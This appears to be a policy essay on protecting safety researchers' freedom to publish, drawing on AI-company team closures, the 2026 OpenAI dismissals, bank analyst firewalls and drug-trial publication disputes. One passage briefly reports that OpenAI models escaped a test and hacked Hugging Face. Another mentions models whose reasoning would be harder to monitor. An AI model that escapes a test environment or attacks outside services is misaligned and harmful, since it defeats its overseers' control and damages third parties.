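OpenAI has since begun supporting outside academics, at universities such as Chicago and Columbia, through its Economic Research Exchange. OpenAI describes the work as independent inquiry. It doesn't say on the programme's page whether it may review or stop their papers.

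### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability) team, which had no connection with Facebook's parent company, published findings that embarrassed its employer, apparently without any firewall. In 2020, users had complained that Twitter's software for cropping photographs preferred white faces. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) tested which face the software chose from each pair. Its choices departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and by 8% in favour of women. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically, and in summer 2021 it offered prizes to outsiders who could find further biases.

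In October 2021 Twitter released a more awkward result, even though the researchers could not explain it. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, compared users whose timelines were arranged by an algorithm with a randomly chosen group who saw posts in chronological order. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm boosted politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left.

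Elon Musk bought the company a year later. In early November 2022 it laid off about half its staff, including nearly everyone on the META team. Because the cuts were broad, they are weak evidence that Musk objected to the team's findings. But the team's only real protection had been the previous managers' tolerance of criticism, which ended when those managers left. Even a contractual right to publish would have protected only the papers already under way.

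Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that Microsoft then laid off those who remained. In a recording Platformer obtained, a vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models into customers' hands quickly.

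The team had warned that Bing's new image generator could imitate living artists so closely that people could hardly tell the pictures from the originals. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the team's main proposals, but Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the warning. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules, but removed the people who worked closely with product teams and argued with them.

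Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of roughly two dozen people in September 2022 and its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the Responsible AI staff to generative AI products and said their work would continue there. In 2021, Karen Hao had already reported in MIT Technology Review that executives had steered the Responsible AI team towards algorithmic bias and away from the spread of misinformation, where a fix might have reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

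### The argument for putting safety inside research

Companies that merge such teams usually say they want the researchers closer to the product. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should shape decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team is less able to delay a product when it reports to the people building it.

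OpenAI had already disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had taken over some of AGI Readiness's projects, and moved its seven members elsewhere (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this in August. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both, senior staff in separate groups handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these staff all report to the head of safety.

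TNW makes a good case for such an arrangement. Engineers can ignore a central team's warnings, and the team's members may understand the models less well than the people who build them. OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so somebody there could still delay a launch.

But this mostly concerns whether a launch is safe, not whether researchers can publish. A Norvel researcher who sits with the chatbot engineers may get a dangerous answer fixed within days. She may also find it harder to publish a paper about how long the engineers ignored it, because their manager writes her appraisal. Norvel could have both embedded and separate researchers. A company with only embedded researchers will probably fix more faults than it reports.

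The number of departures also makes OpenAI's arrangements hard to rely on. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and several other senior safety staff left that summer. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that Altman sets up structures to constrain him in the future, but when the time comes "he does away with whatever the structure was". Wainwright is a critic, and some team closures followed a leader's departure, which can happen at any company. Still, OpenAI closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment in under two years, which is a lot even for a company growing so fast.

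### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR to independently audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

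On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the directors' Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny acting outside their jobs. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)), and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

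| Researcher | The researcher's account | What OpenAI has not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him in a meeting, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He says the rules were still taking shape during the investigation and that he tried to follow them. | What he told METR that he should not have, and which rule forbade it |
| Balesni | He discussed with outsiders a joint commitment by AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says directors and senior executives knew, and that he removed sensitive details from what he shared. | Which material it objected to, and whether anyone had approved it |
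| Wang | OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. | Whether it accepts that account, and whether she did anything else |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). The three dismissed employees also deny leaking a story to The Information about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and say the story damaged their work. They had heard rumours of a leaked memo to the board, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

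The letter doesn't show that they followed the rules. By their own account, Wang opened a message she should not have seen and Balesni gave outsiders material derived from his work. Part of their defence is that they followed the company's norms "as they stood at the time", but there may have been a written policy that most people ignored. Still, a company that dismisses three people for breaking clear rules could name those rules without revealing the secrets, and could say whether it checked how other staff had dealt with METR. Google faced a similar problem when it faulted Gebru for missing a deadline that its researchers often missed.

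OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence. A detailed account could expose confidential information or lead to a lawsuit, and employers rarely discuss why they dismissed someone. But the silence does harm even if the company was right. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. A cautious researcher who can't tell what her colleagues did wrong will probably avoid outsiders altogether.

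The letter asks OpenAI to carry out its plan to place outside evaluators in the company, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The last request would be easiest to meet and might have prevented the dispute. California's SB 53 would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations, since METR is not among the recipients it protects.

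As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no reinstatement, lawsuit or published finding, and none of the three oversight bodies seems to have replied publicly. A firewall's fourth protection would have given the researchers a written charge and a decision-maker outside their management chain, though it would not have guaranteed their jobs. Following such a procedure would also have given OpenAI a much better answer to its critics.

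An earlier case raises the same difficulty. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, over alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had previously reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security. That is only his account, but a reporting line to the board protects researchers only if they can use it without getting into trouble.

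### How the teams score

| Team | Own budget | Line to the board | Protected computing power | Safeguards on dismissal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | No; quarterly allocation | Informal, while Sutskever was a director | Promised, but reportedly not delivered | None known | Closed in May 2024 |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | None known | Its leader advised the board | None known | None known | Split up in October 2024 |
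| OpenAI economic research | None known | No; through global affairs | None known | None known | Still running in 2026 |
| Twitter META | None known | None known | None known | None known | Cut in November 2022 |
| Microsoft ethics and society | None known | None known | None known | None known | Closed in March 2023 |
| Meta Responsible AI | None known | None known | None known | None known | Split up in November 2023 |

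Any private assurances these teams may have had did not keep them going. The table can't show whether firewalls work, because none of the teams had one, but it suggests that a separate name, a famous leader and a public promise together give a team very little protection.

Anthropic has a better record of publishing bad news, but apparently no firewall either. Saunders points to two papers it released voluntarily. In one, some users regretted personal decisions they had handed to its model Claude. In the other, junior engineers who used its coding tool did not finish their tasks much faster, and they understood the work less well. He notes that the company chooses what to release and has a commercial reason to keep publishing such results, because part of its reputation rests on them.

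An outside trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the 2024 version of the company's safety policy named an officer to oversee its commitments and gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches. Neither the trust nor the policy gives a research team its own funding or the right to publish. As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a team with all four protections.

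### Wall Street's firewall

Investment banks have tried separating their research analysts from their investment bankers, and economists have measured the result. A bank's analysts tell investors which shares to buy, while its investment bankers earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. In the late 1990s many analysts earned more if they helped to win banking business, and an analyst who told investors to sell could lose her employer a client. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately ridiculed shares that the firm was recommending.

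Ten large banks settled with Spitzer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators in April 2003 for about $1.4 billion, and two more joined in 2004. Most of the settlement's detailed rules have an obvious equivalent at Norvel.

| Rule for the banks | Equivalent at Norvel |
|---|---|
| Senior management sets the research budget without advice from the bankers. | The chatbot division has no say in the patient-harm group's budget. |
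| Bankers can't influence analysts' pay, which can't depend on banking revenue. | Chatbot sales don't affect the researchers' bonuses. |
| Bankers have no part in choosing which companies analysts cover. | The chatbot division can't refuse a topic. |
| Analysts have separate offices, managers and lawyers. | The group has its own manager and its own lawyer to check papers. |
| A lawyer or compliance officer attends certain conversations between analysts and bankers. | A compliance officer attends when product managers discuss an unpublished finding with its author. |
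| A bank that stops covering a company issues a final report and gives its reason. | When Norvel ends a study, it publishes the results so far and explains why it stopped. |

The banks also had to spend $432.5 million over five years on independent research for their customers, so that investors could compare it with the banks' own advice.

Analysts' recommendations did become less optimistic. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of all ratings in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. But share prices crashed in between, which would have made honest analysts more pessimistic too. Much of the change also came before the settlement took effect. Barber and colleagues attribute part of it to a 2002 industry rule that made every firm disclose how many of its ratings were buys, holds and sells.

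A better test compares analysts who rate the same company at the same time, since a market crash should affect them all. If analysts whose bank does business with the company rate it more highly than the others do, the gap is a sign of bias. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms analysts with such a connection were no longer more likely to issue favourable ratings, but were still reluctant to issue unfavourable ones. Judging by share price reactions, recommendations overall also became less informative to investors, perhaps partly because many banks had moved from five grades to three.

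Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, found that the bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled and remained strong at the others, which had to follow the new industry rules but not the settlement. This is the best evidence that a firewall can change what researchers publish. It doesn't show which part of the settlement reduced the bias, though, and the banks that settled had also paid large penalties and received terrible publicity.

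The rules needed continued policing. In 2010 the SEC and the banks asked a federal judge to relax several terms, and he refused to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone. In December 2014 FINRA, the industry's regulator, fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for letting their analysts help compete for work on a share sale that Toys "R" Us planned in 2010 but never carried out, and for offering favourable coverage. Seven of the ten had signed the earlier settlement.

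### What would work at an AI company

Norvel could copy the rules on budgets, pay and topics almost word for word. The final report is probably the most valuable idea, because outsiders normally can't see the studies a company abandons. If the accounts of OpenAI's five economic projects are right, such a rule would have required the company to explain publicly why it stopped each one.

Complete separation would do more harm at Norvel than at a bank. An analyst can study a company from its public accounts, but the patient-harm researcher needs conversations, unreleased models and engineers who will answer her questions. The chaperone rule is a sensible compromise because it lets people talk while making it harder for a manager to pressure an author. The researcher would also need guaranteed access to data, which the settlement did not need to cover. Pay is harder to fix because AI companies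 give researchers shares. Even if her bonus did not depend on chatbot sales, publishing a damaging paper just before a stock market listing could cost her a lot of money.

It would also be much harder to measure whether the firewall worked. Dozens of analysts may rate the same company, so economists can compare analysts who have a conflict of interest with those who don't. But usually nobody outside Norvel can repeat a study of its patient records. Regulators could partly fix this by letting an outside team examine a random sample of the same records each year and comparing its results with Norvel's.

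The banks that settled also faced a prosecutor who held embarrassing emails, a court order, and a regulator that could fine them again, whereas AI companies have made their promises to research teams voluntarily. Banks outside the settlement were bound by industry rules on the same subject, but their analysts went on favouring clients, which is a reason not to rely on weaker pressure.

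## Do publication rights in contracts hold? The record in medicine

A drug company that wants to test a product on patients usually pays doctors at a university or hospital to help run the trial. The company is the sponsor, and the doctor in charge is the investigator. Because the investigator doesn't work for the sponsor, the two sides sign a contract, which often sets out who may publish the results. Researchers have compared hundreds of these contracts with the papers that followed. There is therefore much better evidence from medicine than from AI on whether a right to publish holds when the company dislikes the result.

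### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories wanted to prove that Synthroid, its thyroid hormone pill, worked better than competing versions. It approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had recently reported that the hormone content of different pills varied widely and had named Synthroid among those she preferred. Both sides expected Synthroid to prove better, according to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA.

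The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 made the study's data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She assumed the wording was routine, but the University of California did not let sponsors veto publication. It gave them 30 days to comment on a paper, and 60 more if they needed to file for a patent. The university had no general requirement for central review of such contracts until 1993, so nobody there caught the clause.

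Boots Pharmaceuticals then took over Flint and the study, for which it paid $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids four pills in random order, each for at least six weeks. Two were brand-name drugs, including Synthroid, and two were generics. By the end of 1990, the results showed that the four pills were equivalent. The team estimated that switching to the cheaper ones could save Americans $356 million a year.

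Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It sent UCSF scores of complaints, some about Dong not following procedures that the study plan had never required. Boots staff had inspected the work about three times a year without raising any serious objection. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor problems.

Dong sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994, and JAMA scheduled it for 25 January 1995. She withdrew it 12 days beforehand. One university lawyer had told her that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one advised that the contract overrode her general right to publish. The new lawyer also said that UCSF would not defend her or her co-authors if Boots sued. Boots was about to sell its drug business, so the university feared a claim for very large damages. BASF bought the business that March for $1.4 billion. In July, company employees published the team's data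 without acknowledging the people who had collected it, and reached the opposite conclusion. One of the employees was an associate editor of the journal that published their article.

Rennie thinks UCSF could have asked a judge to rule on whether the clause was reasonable, since Boots knew it was hiring a university researcher with a duty to publish. The idea was dropped because the researchers expected a long court case and feared they would have to defend themselves if they published. Rennie doubts that Boots would have sued if UCSF had supported them. He may be right, but Dong would have borne much of the risk.

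Two outsiders ended the stalemate. The Wall Street Journal exposed the affair in April 1996. On 7 November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that by then sold Synthroid, and said the company had broken the law in promoting the drug. The agency also noted that Knoll had kept Dong's results to itself. Knoll's president met the head of UCSF 18 days later and agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997.

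The paper appeared more than six years after the study ended, but Boots and Knoll used the veto for only the last 27 months. Most of the earlier delay came from objections and replies, which a contract without a veto could also have allowed. In those earlier years, a firm deadline like the one in the Norvel researcher's clause would have helped Dong more than removing the veto.

The Los Angeles Times put the cost to consumers at more than $2 billion. That estimate assumes many doctors would have changed their prescriptions, but one specialist was still advising patients in 1997 to stay on their current pill. Knoll reached a tentative settlement with consumers that summer, according to the Daily Bruin (1997). By then Boots had completed its sale, and Synthroid had stayed dominant throughout.

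### Nancy Olivieri's warnings about deferiprone

People with the blood disease thalassaemia need regular transfusions, and the iron from these builds up in the body and damages the liver and other organs. The standard drug for removing the iron is so hard to take that some patients stop taking it. In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing a pill called deferiprone as an alternative. The Canadian drug company Apotex sponsored two trials, one comparing the pill with the standard drug and the other following patients who had been taking the pill for years.

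The fullest account of the Olivieri case is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a committee of inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers commissioned. Under the 1993 contract for the comparison trial, everything Olivieri learned was to "remain secret and confidential" during the trial and for a year afterwards, and she could publish nothing without Apotex's written approval. These terms complied with the University of Toronto's policy, which let sponsors impose a 12-month publication ban. But the trial's scientific plan, which the hospital's ethics board approved, encouraged the investigators to publish and gave Apotex only a right to review. Neither the hospital nor the university formally approved the contract.

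The first sign of danger came from the other trial, where 10 of 21 long-term patients showed signs by August 1995 that the pill was becoming less effective. Early in 1996 Olivieri concluded that this was a real risk, which Apotex disputed. The contract for that trial, signed in October 1995, had no confidentiality clause. When she moved to tell patients, as the chair of the ethics board had directed, the company ended both trials on 24 May 1996 and threatened legal action if she informed them or anyone else.

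So Olivieri received legal threats over data her contract left her free to discuss. Apotex could end either trial at any time, which gave it leverage without a publication veto. The university abolished its 12-month rule in March 2001, and the dean of medicine said the new policy would probably have prevented the whole conflict. That seems doubtful, because the new policy dealt with secrecy clauses and the trial that revealed the first risk didn't have one.

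Olivieri defied the threats and told her patients. Later in 1996 she presented her results at a scientific meeting, although Apotex tried to stop her. In February 1997 she identified a second possible risk, worsening liver scarring, and promptly informed patients and regulators. Her full paper appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in August 1998. Doctors waited about two years for it, far less than for Dong's paper, even though Olivieri was reporting a possible danger and Dong only an unnecessary expense.

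Legal help probably explains part of the difference. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, paid for Olivieri's lawyers during the first two years. Her university gave her much less help. Its officials acknowledged that Apotex was behaving inappropriately, but apart from some ineffective requests in 1996, they did nothing to defend her academic freedom until early 1999. During the same period the university was negotiating with Apotex for the largest donation in its history. In 1998 the two agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. The donation gave officials a reason to avoid a fight, though it doesn't prove that this was why they held back.

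In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as director of her clinical programme. Scientists from abroad and two academic associations intervened, and within three weeks the hospital restored her authority and promised financial support if Apotex sued her.

In an earlier review for the hospital, in 1998, Arnold Naimark concluded that Olivieri should have reported her findings to the ethics board sooner. She questioned his objectivity because the University of Manitoba had received $120,000 from Apotex while he was the university's president, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Olivieri medical dispute settled*. The CAUT inquiry rejected his finding on the ground that her patients were no longer in a trial when she discovered the second risk. CAUT had supported her, so it wasn't neutral either. But three independent bodies issued further decisions after its inquiry, and CAUT's *Supplement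 to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2002) records her exoneration.

The scientific argument ended less clearly. European regulators granted deferiprone a restricted licence in 1999, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whom existing treatment did not help enough. Olivieri had a duty to speak even if she was not right about everything. As the inquiry argued, patients can't give informed consent to stay in a trial if the investigator reasonably suspects a risk and doesn't tell them.

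Olivieri settled with the hospital and the university in November 2002 (*Olivieri saga ends with deal*, The Varsity, 2002). CAUT's *Olivieri wins settlement* called the outcome a vindication. Her dispute with Apotex continued, and CAUT was still publishing material about the company's case against her in December 2008, more than 12 years after the first threat.

These were extreme cases, but milder interference was fairly common. In a survey of about 2,100 life scientists that JAMA published alongside Dong's paper, 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of these, 28% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) had done so at least partly to slow the spread of unwelcome findings. Rennie notes that the survey didn't establish whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

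### The editors' rules of 2001

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidelines were used by more than 500 journals, issued a joint statement on sponsored research. Under the new rules, authors should have access to all the data from their trial, they or an independent committee should control the decision to publish, and investigators should help to design the trial. Editors could reject a paper if the sponsor had claimed control over the authors' right to publish.

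The threat had a gap, because an editor can refuse only a paper that somebody submits. If Boots had blocked Dong's study before she wrote to JAMA, no editor would have known there was anything to refuse.

Medical schools had also signed many contracts that fell short of the new standard. Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University interviewed officials at 108 of the 122 American medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002. According to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002), at the typical school only 1% of contracts for trials at several hospitals gave authors access to all the data, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication. Only about 40% had any terms on who controlled the manuscript.

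The interviews began only weeks after the editors' statement, so these figures describe the problem the editors faced and can't show whether their rules worked. They also don't mean that sponsors could veto 99% of papers, because a contract may contain neither a guarantee nor a veto. Schulman explained the results by saying that institutions had told his team "they feel almost powerless in these contracts" (California Healthline, *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds*, 2002). A school that insisted on better terms could lose the trial to another school.

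In a 2004 survey of research administrators at 107 medical schools, published in 2005 by Michelle Mello and colleagues, about 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether results should be published. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 41% would let it forbid investigators to share data with outsiders after the trial. Some offices may also have applied their policies less strictly than the administrators described, just as a good policy at UCSF had not stopped Dong from signing her contract.

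In 2005, the American Medical Association was also working with drug companies to remove gag clauses from contracts, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*.

### What the papers left out

Two research teams read the trial protocols, the detailed plans that investigators submit to an ethics committee, instead of relying on administrators' answers. A protocol often describes the publication agreement, so the teams could compare that description with what readers learned from the published paper.

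*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a 2006 JAMA paper by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examined 44 company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 protocols contained other restrictions. In 16 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published papers mentioned these powers.

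The team then read 44 protocols from 2004, three years after the editors' statement, and found restrictions in 41 of them, compared with 40 in the earlier group. The editors' rules apparently made almost no difference to what companies wrote into Danish protocols. The BMJ reported that the researchers were later formally accused of scientific misconduct over the study.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) made a much larger comparison, covering 647 trials with company involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols for 456 of these trials mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company had the right to block a paper, or at least to review it. Only 39 agreements left the investigators unrestricted, and most of those were in trials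 that the investigators ran themselves.

The 86% figure doesn't show how many companies could have stopped a paper, because many protocols were too vague for the team to distinguish a veto from a right to comment. Under the 60-day clause, Norvel has a right to comment, but the researcher can still publish.

It gives much stronger evidence that readers rarely learned about the agreements. Of the trials that let the company block or review papers, 240 led to a journal article.

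| What the article told readers about the restriction | Articles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 177 (74%) |
| The company could review or block the paper | 45 (19%) |
| The authors had been free to publish | 18 (8%) |

Twenty-five articles suggested that their authors had published without restriction, but the protocols contradicted 18 of them. Some authors may have thought a company's right to comment was harmless and honestly described themselves as free, while others may never have read the agreement closely.

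Kasenda and colleagues found published articles for 61% of the restricted trials and 72% of the unrestricted ones. The difference is in the direction one would expect if restrictions kept results out of print, but with only 39 unrestricted trials, chance could easily explain it. Investigators also ran most of the unrestricted trials, which may have differed in other ways. The team did not ask the investigators whether a company had used its powers.

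### A right to publish without the data

A company doesn't need a veto if its own staff analyse the data and help write the paper. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined who did this work in the 200 most recent late-stage trials in leading medical journals that met its criteria. Companies had paid for all of the trials, and every paper had at least one academic author.

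| Part of the work | Company involved | Academic authors involved |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 92% | 84% |
| Data analysis | 73% | 40% |
| Reporting | 87% | 99% |

Academics nearly always helped write the papers, but in about half of the trials the company or a contractor analysed the data without them. Academics did everything themselves in only eight trials. The corresponding author, whom readers contact with questions, was an academic in 96% of the papers.

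The team also sent a questionnaire to the lead academic author of each trial, and 80 of the 200 answered. Most were satisfied, and 67 were still working with the company or would do so again. Nine reported disagreements with the company, and only three reported that it had delayed publication. Sixty-three said they had access to the complete data, though one of them said he or she had to ask the company to run each analysis in its own database.

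These answers probably make the arrangement look better than it is. The team started from published papers in top journals, so the survey could not reach investigators whose studies a company had kept from being published. Authors who had a dispute with a sponsor may also have been less willing to reply. Even so, 17 of the 80 described work by company staff or contractors that the published paper did not disclose.

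Eight authors added that their contract let the company comment on the paper but not approve it. But in six of those eight trials, company employees were co-authors, and every co-author normally has to approve a paper before it goes to a journal. This gave the company something close to the veto it had given up in the contract. The Norvel researcher could have the same problem if she needed a product engineer as a co-author. Her clause should let her thank him for his help and publish without his consent.

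Company-funded trials can be independent. In *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, Rasmussen and Lundh (2018) point to the few in which academics controlled the database, did their own analysis and could publish freely. They want academics to refuse any trial in which the company demands control. But an academic who refuses may lose a large grant and a paper in a famous journal, and the company can ask somebody else.

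### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

The next reform closed the gap in the editors' 2001 rules. In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the New York attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine had failed to help children and might have harmed them. The company settled that August without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

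In September 2004 the journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if it was in a public register before the first patient joined. An entry describes the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome the investigators intend to measure. The rule covered trials that began recruiting from July 2005, and older trials had until September of that year to register.

Sponsors responded within months. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide) reports that the number of entries in the US government's register rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, in five months around the deadline. The timing leaves little doubt that the policy caused the increase, and few other policies in this field have had such a large effect so quickly.

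The rule worked because a company had to register a trial before it knew the result. If it waited until the trial succeeded, it could no longer publish in the journals that doctors trusted most. Once registered, a trial stayed on the public record even if it went badly, so anyone could ask what had happened to it. Editors could also check a registration number in a minute, whereas they rarely saw the contract between a sponsor and an investigator.

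Registration made it much harder to hide the existence of a study, but the editors could not make anyone report what it found. A company that dislikes the result of a registered trial can still choose not to publish it.

### The American reporting law

Congress tried to solve that problem in 2007. Under section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, whoever is responsible for a trial of a drug or medical device must generally post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. The law exempts the earliest safety trials and allows delays for products that the FDA has not yet approved. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, and can lose federal research grants. Detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017.

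For *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% by the end of the study. The reporting rate had stopped improving in mid-2018.

The odds of compliance were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government. Large sponsors also complied more often than small ones. A big drug company, unlike a university professor with one overdue trial, has staff who handle regulatory paperwork and will need the FDA's approval for its next product.

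The FDA had the power to fine sponsors that missed deadlines. At the original rate, a trial that was one year late could have cost its sponsor about $3.65 million. But the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after the law passed, and by then it had not fined anyone.

The law made many results public, including some that companies might have preferred to keep private, but more than a third of those due were still missing when DeVito and colleagues counted. The law also didn't give investigators a right to publish. The sponsor normally posts the results, and an investigator who thinks they show a danger still needs a contract that lets her say so in a paper, or a great deal of courage to publish without one.

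### Who could refuse the company something it wanted

Companies usually gave way when an outside party could withhold something they needed. Boots ignored two UCSF investigations that cleared Dong, because the university could do little to it. Knoll reversed its position within three weeks of a letter from the FDA, which regulated how it could sell Synthroid. Bad publicity had come first and surely helped, so the letter may not fully explain the reversal. In 2005 companies registered thousands of trials because the editors could keep their papers out of the journals that doctors read, and favourable papers help sell drugs.

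University policies often failed because universities wanted the sponsors' money. Journal editors' rules on contracts had little visible effect in Denmark because the editors seldom saw the contracts and had no power over papers that were never submitted. An effective gatekeeper therefore also needs a way to find out that a study exists, since a company could otherwise avoid scrutiny by not disclosing the study.

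Publication rights were still useful to individual researchers. If Dong's contract had matched her university's policy, the new lawyer would have had no reason to advise withdrawal. Olivieri's second contract didn't stop Apotex from threatening her, but it would have given her a strong defence in court. Both researchers also needed an institution that would pay for lawyers and accept the risk of a lawsuit, and neither university offered this when it mattered most.

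### Would the same pressure work on an AI developer?

A researcher at an AI company starts from a weaker position than Dong or Olivieri because the company she might embarrass also pays her salary. Boots could threaten Dong but not dismiss her. Olivieri was still a professor and a hospital doctor after years of conflict. When Satrajit Chatterjee fought Google over the chip-design rebuttal, Google, his employer, dismissed him. Having a separate employer gave Dong and Olivieri somewhere to work while they argued, though this advantage was limited because both universities had financial reasons to avoid conflict.

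Journals also have less power over AI developers than over drug companies. A drug company wants its trial in a respected journal because doctors use such papers to decide what to prescribe. Norvel can sell its chatbot with a demonstration and a page of test scores on its website. If every journal refused its papers, Norvel would lose some prestige and perhaps some job applicants, but few clinics would notice, and the researcher who wanted to publish would suffer more than the company.

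The lack of an approval process for AI models may matter most. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to run trials and show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. If it cancelled its main trial to avoid bad results, it couldn't sell the drug. American law has no general requirement of this kind for AI models, although a chatbot that diagnoses disease may count as a medical device. As in the earlier example of a duty to publish, Norvel could respond to a strict reporting rule by cancelling the poor-English study, and still sell its model.

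| | Drug company | Norvel |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researcher? | Usually a university or hospital | Norvel |
| Does it need journals to sell the product? | They help a great deal | Hardly at all |
| Does it have to run the study? | Yes, to win approval | Usually not |
| Can outsiders learn that the study exists? | Yes, from a public register | Only if Norvel or an employee tells them |

An AI register could change the last row with fairly little effort. Before the researcher started work, Norvel would record how many conversations she planned to compare, how doctors would grade them, and that she expected to finish in February 2027. The entry would not reveal secret instructions or patient data. If no result appeared within a year, anybody could ask why. If Norvel cancelled the study, the entry would stay in the register, with the date of the cancellation and the reason for it.

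But someone would have to make Norvel use it. A large hospital chain could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer registered its patient-safety studies and reported the results. Norvel wants that contract as much as a drug company wants a paper in a famous journal. A government health service could set the same condition for every bidder.

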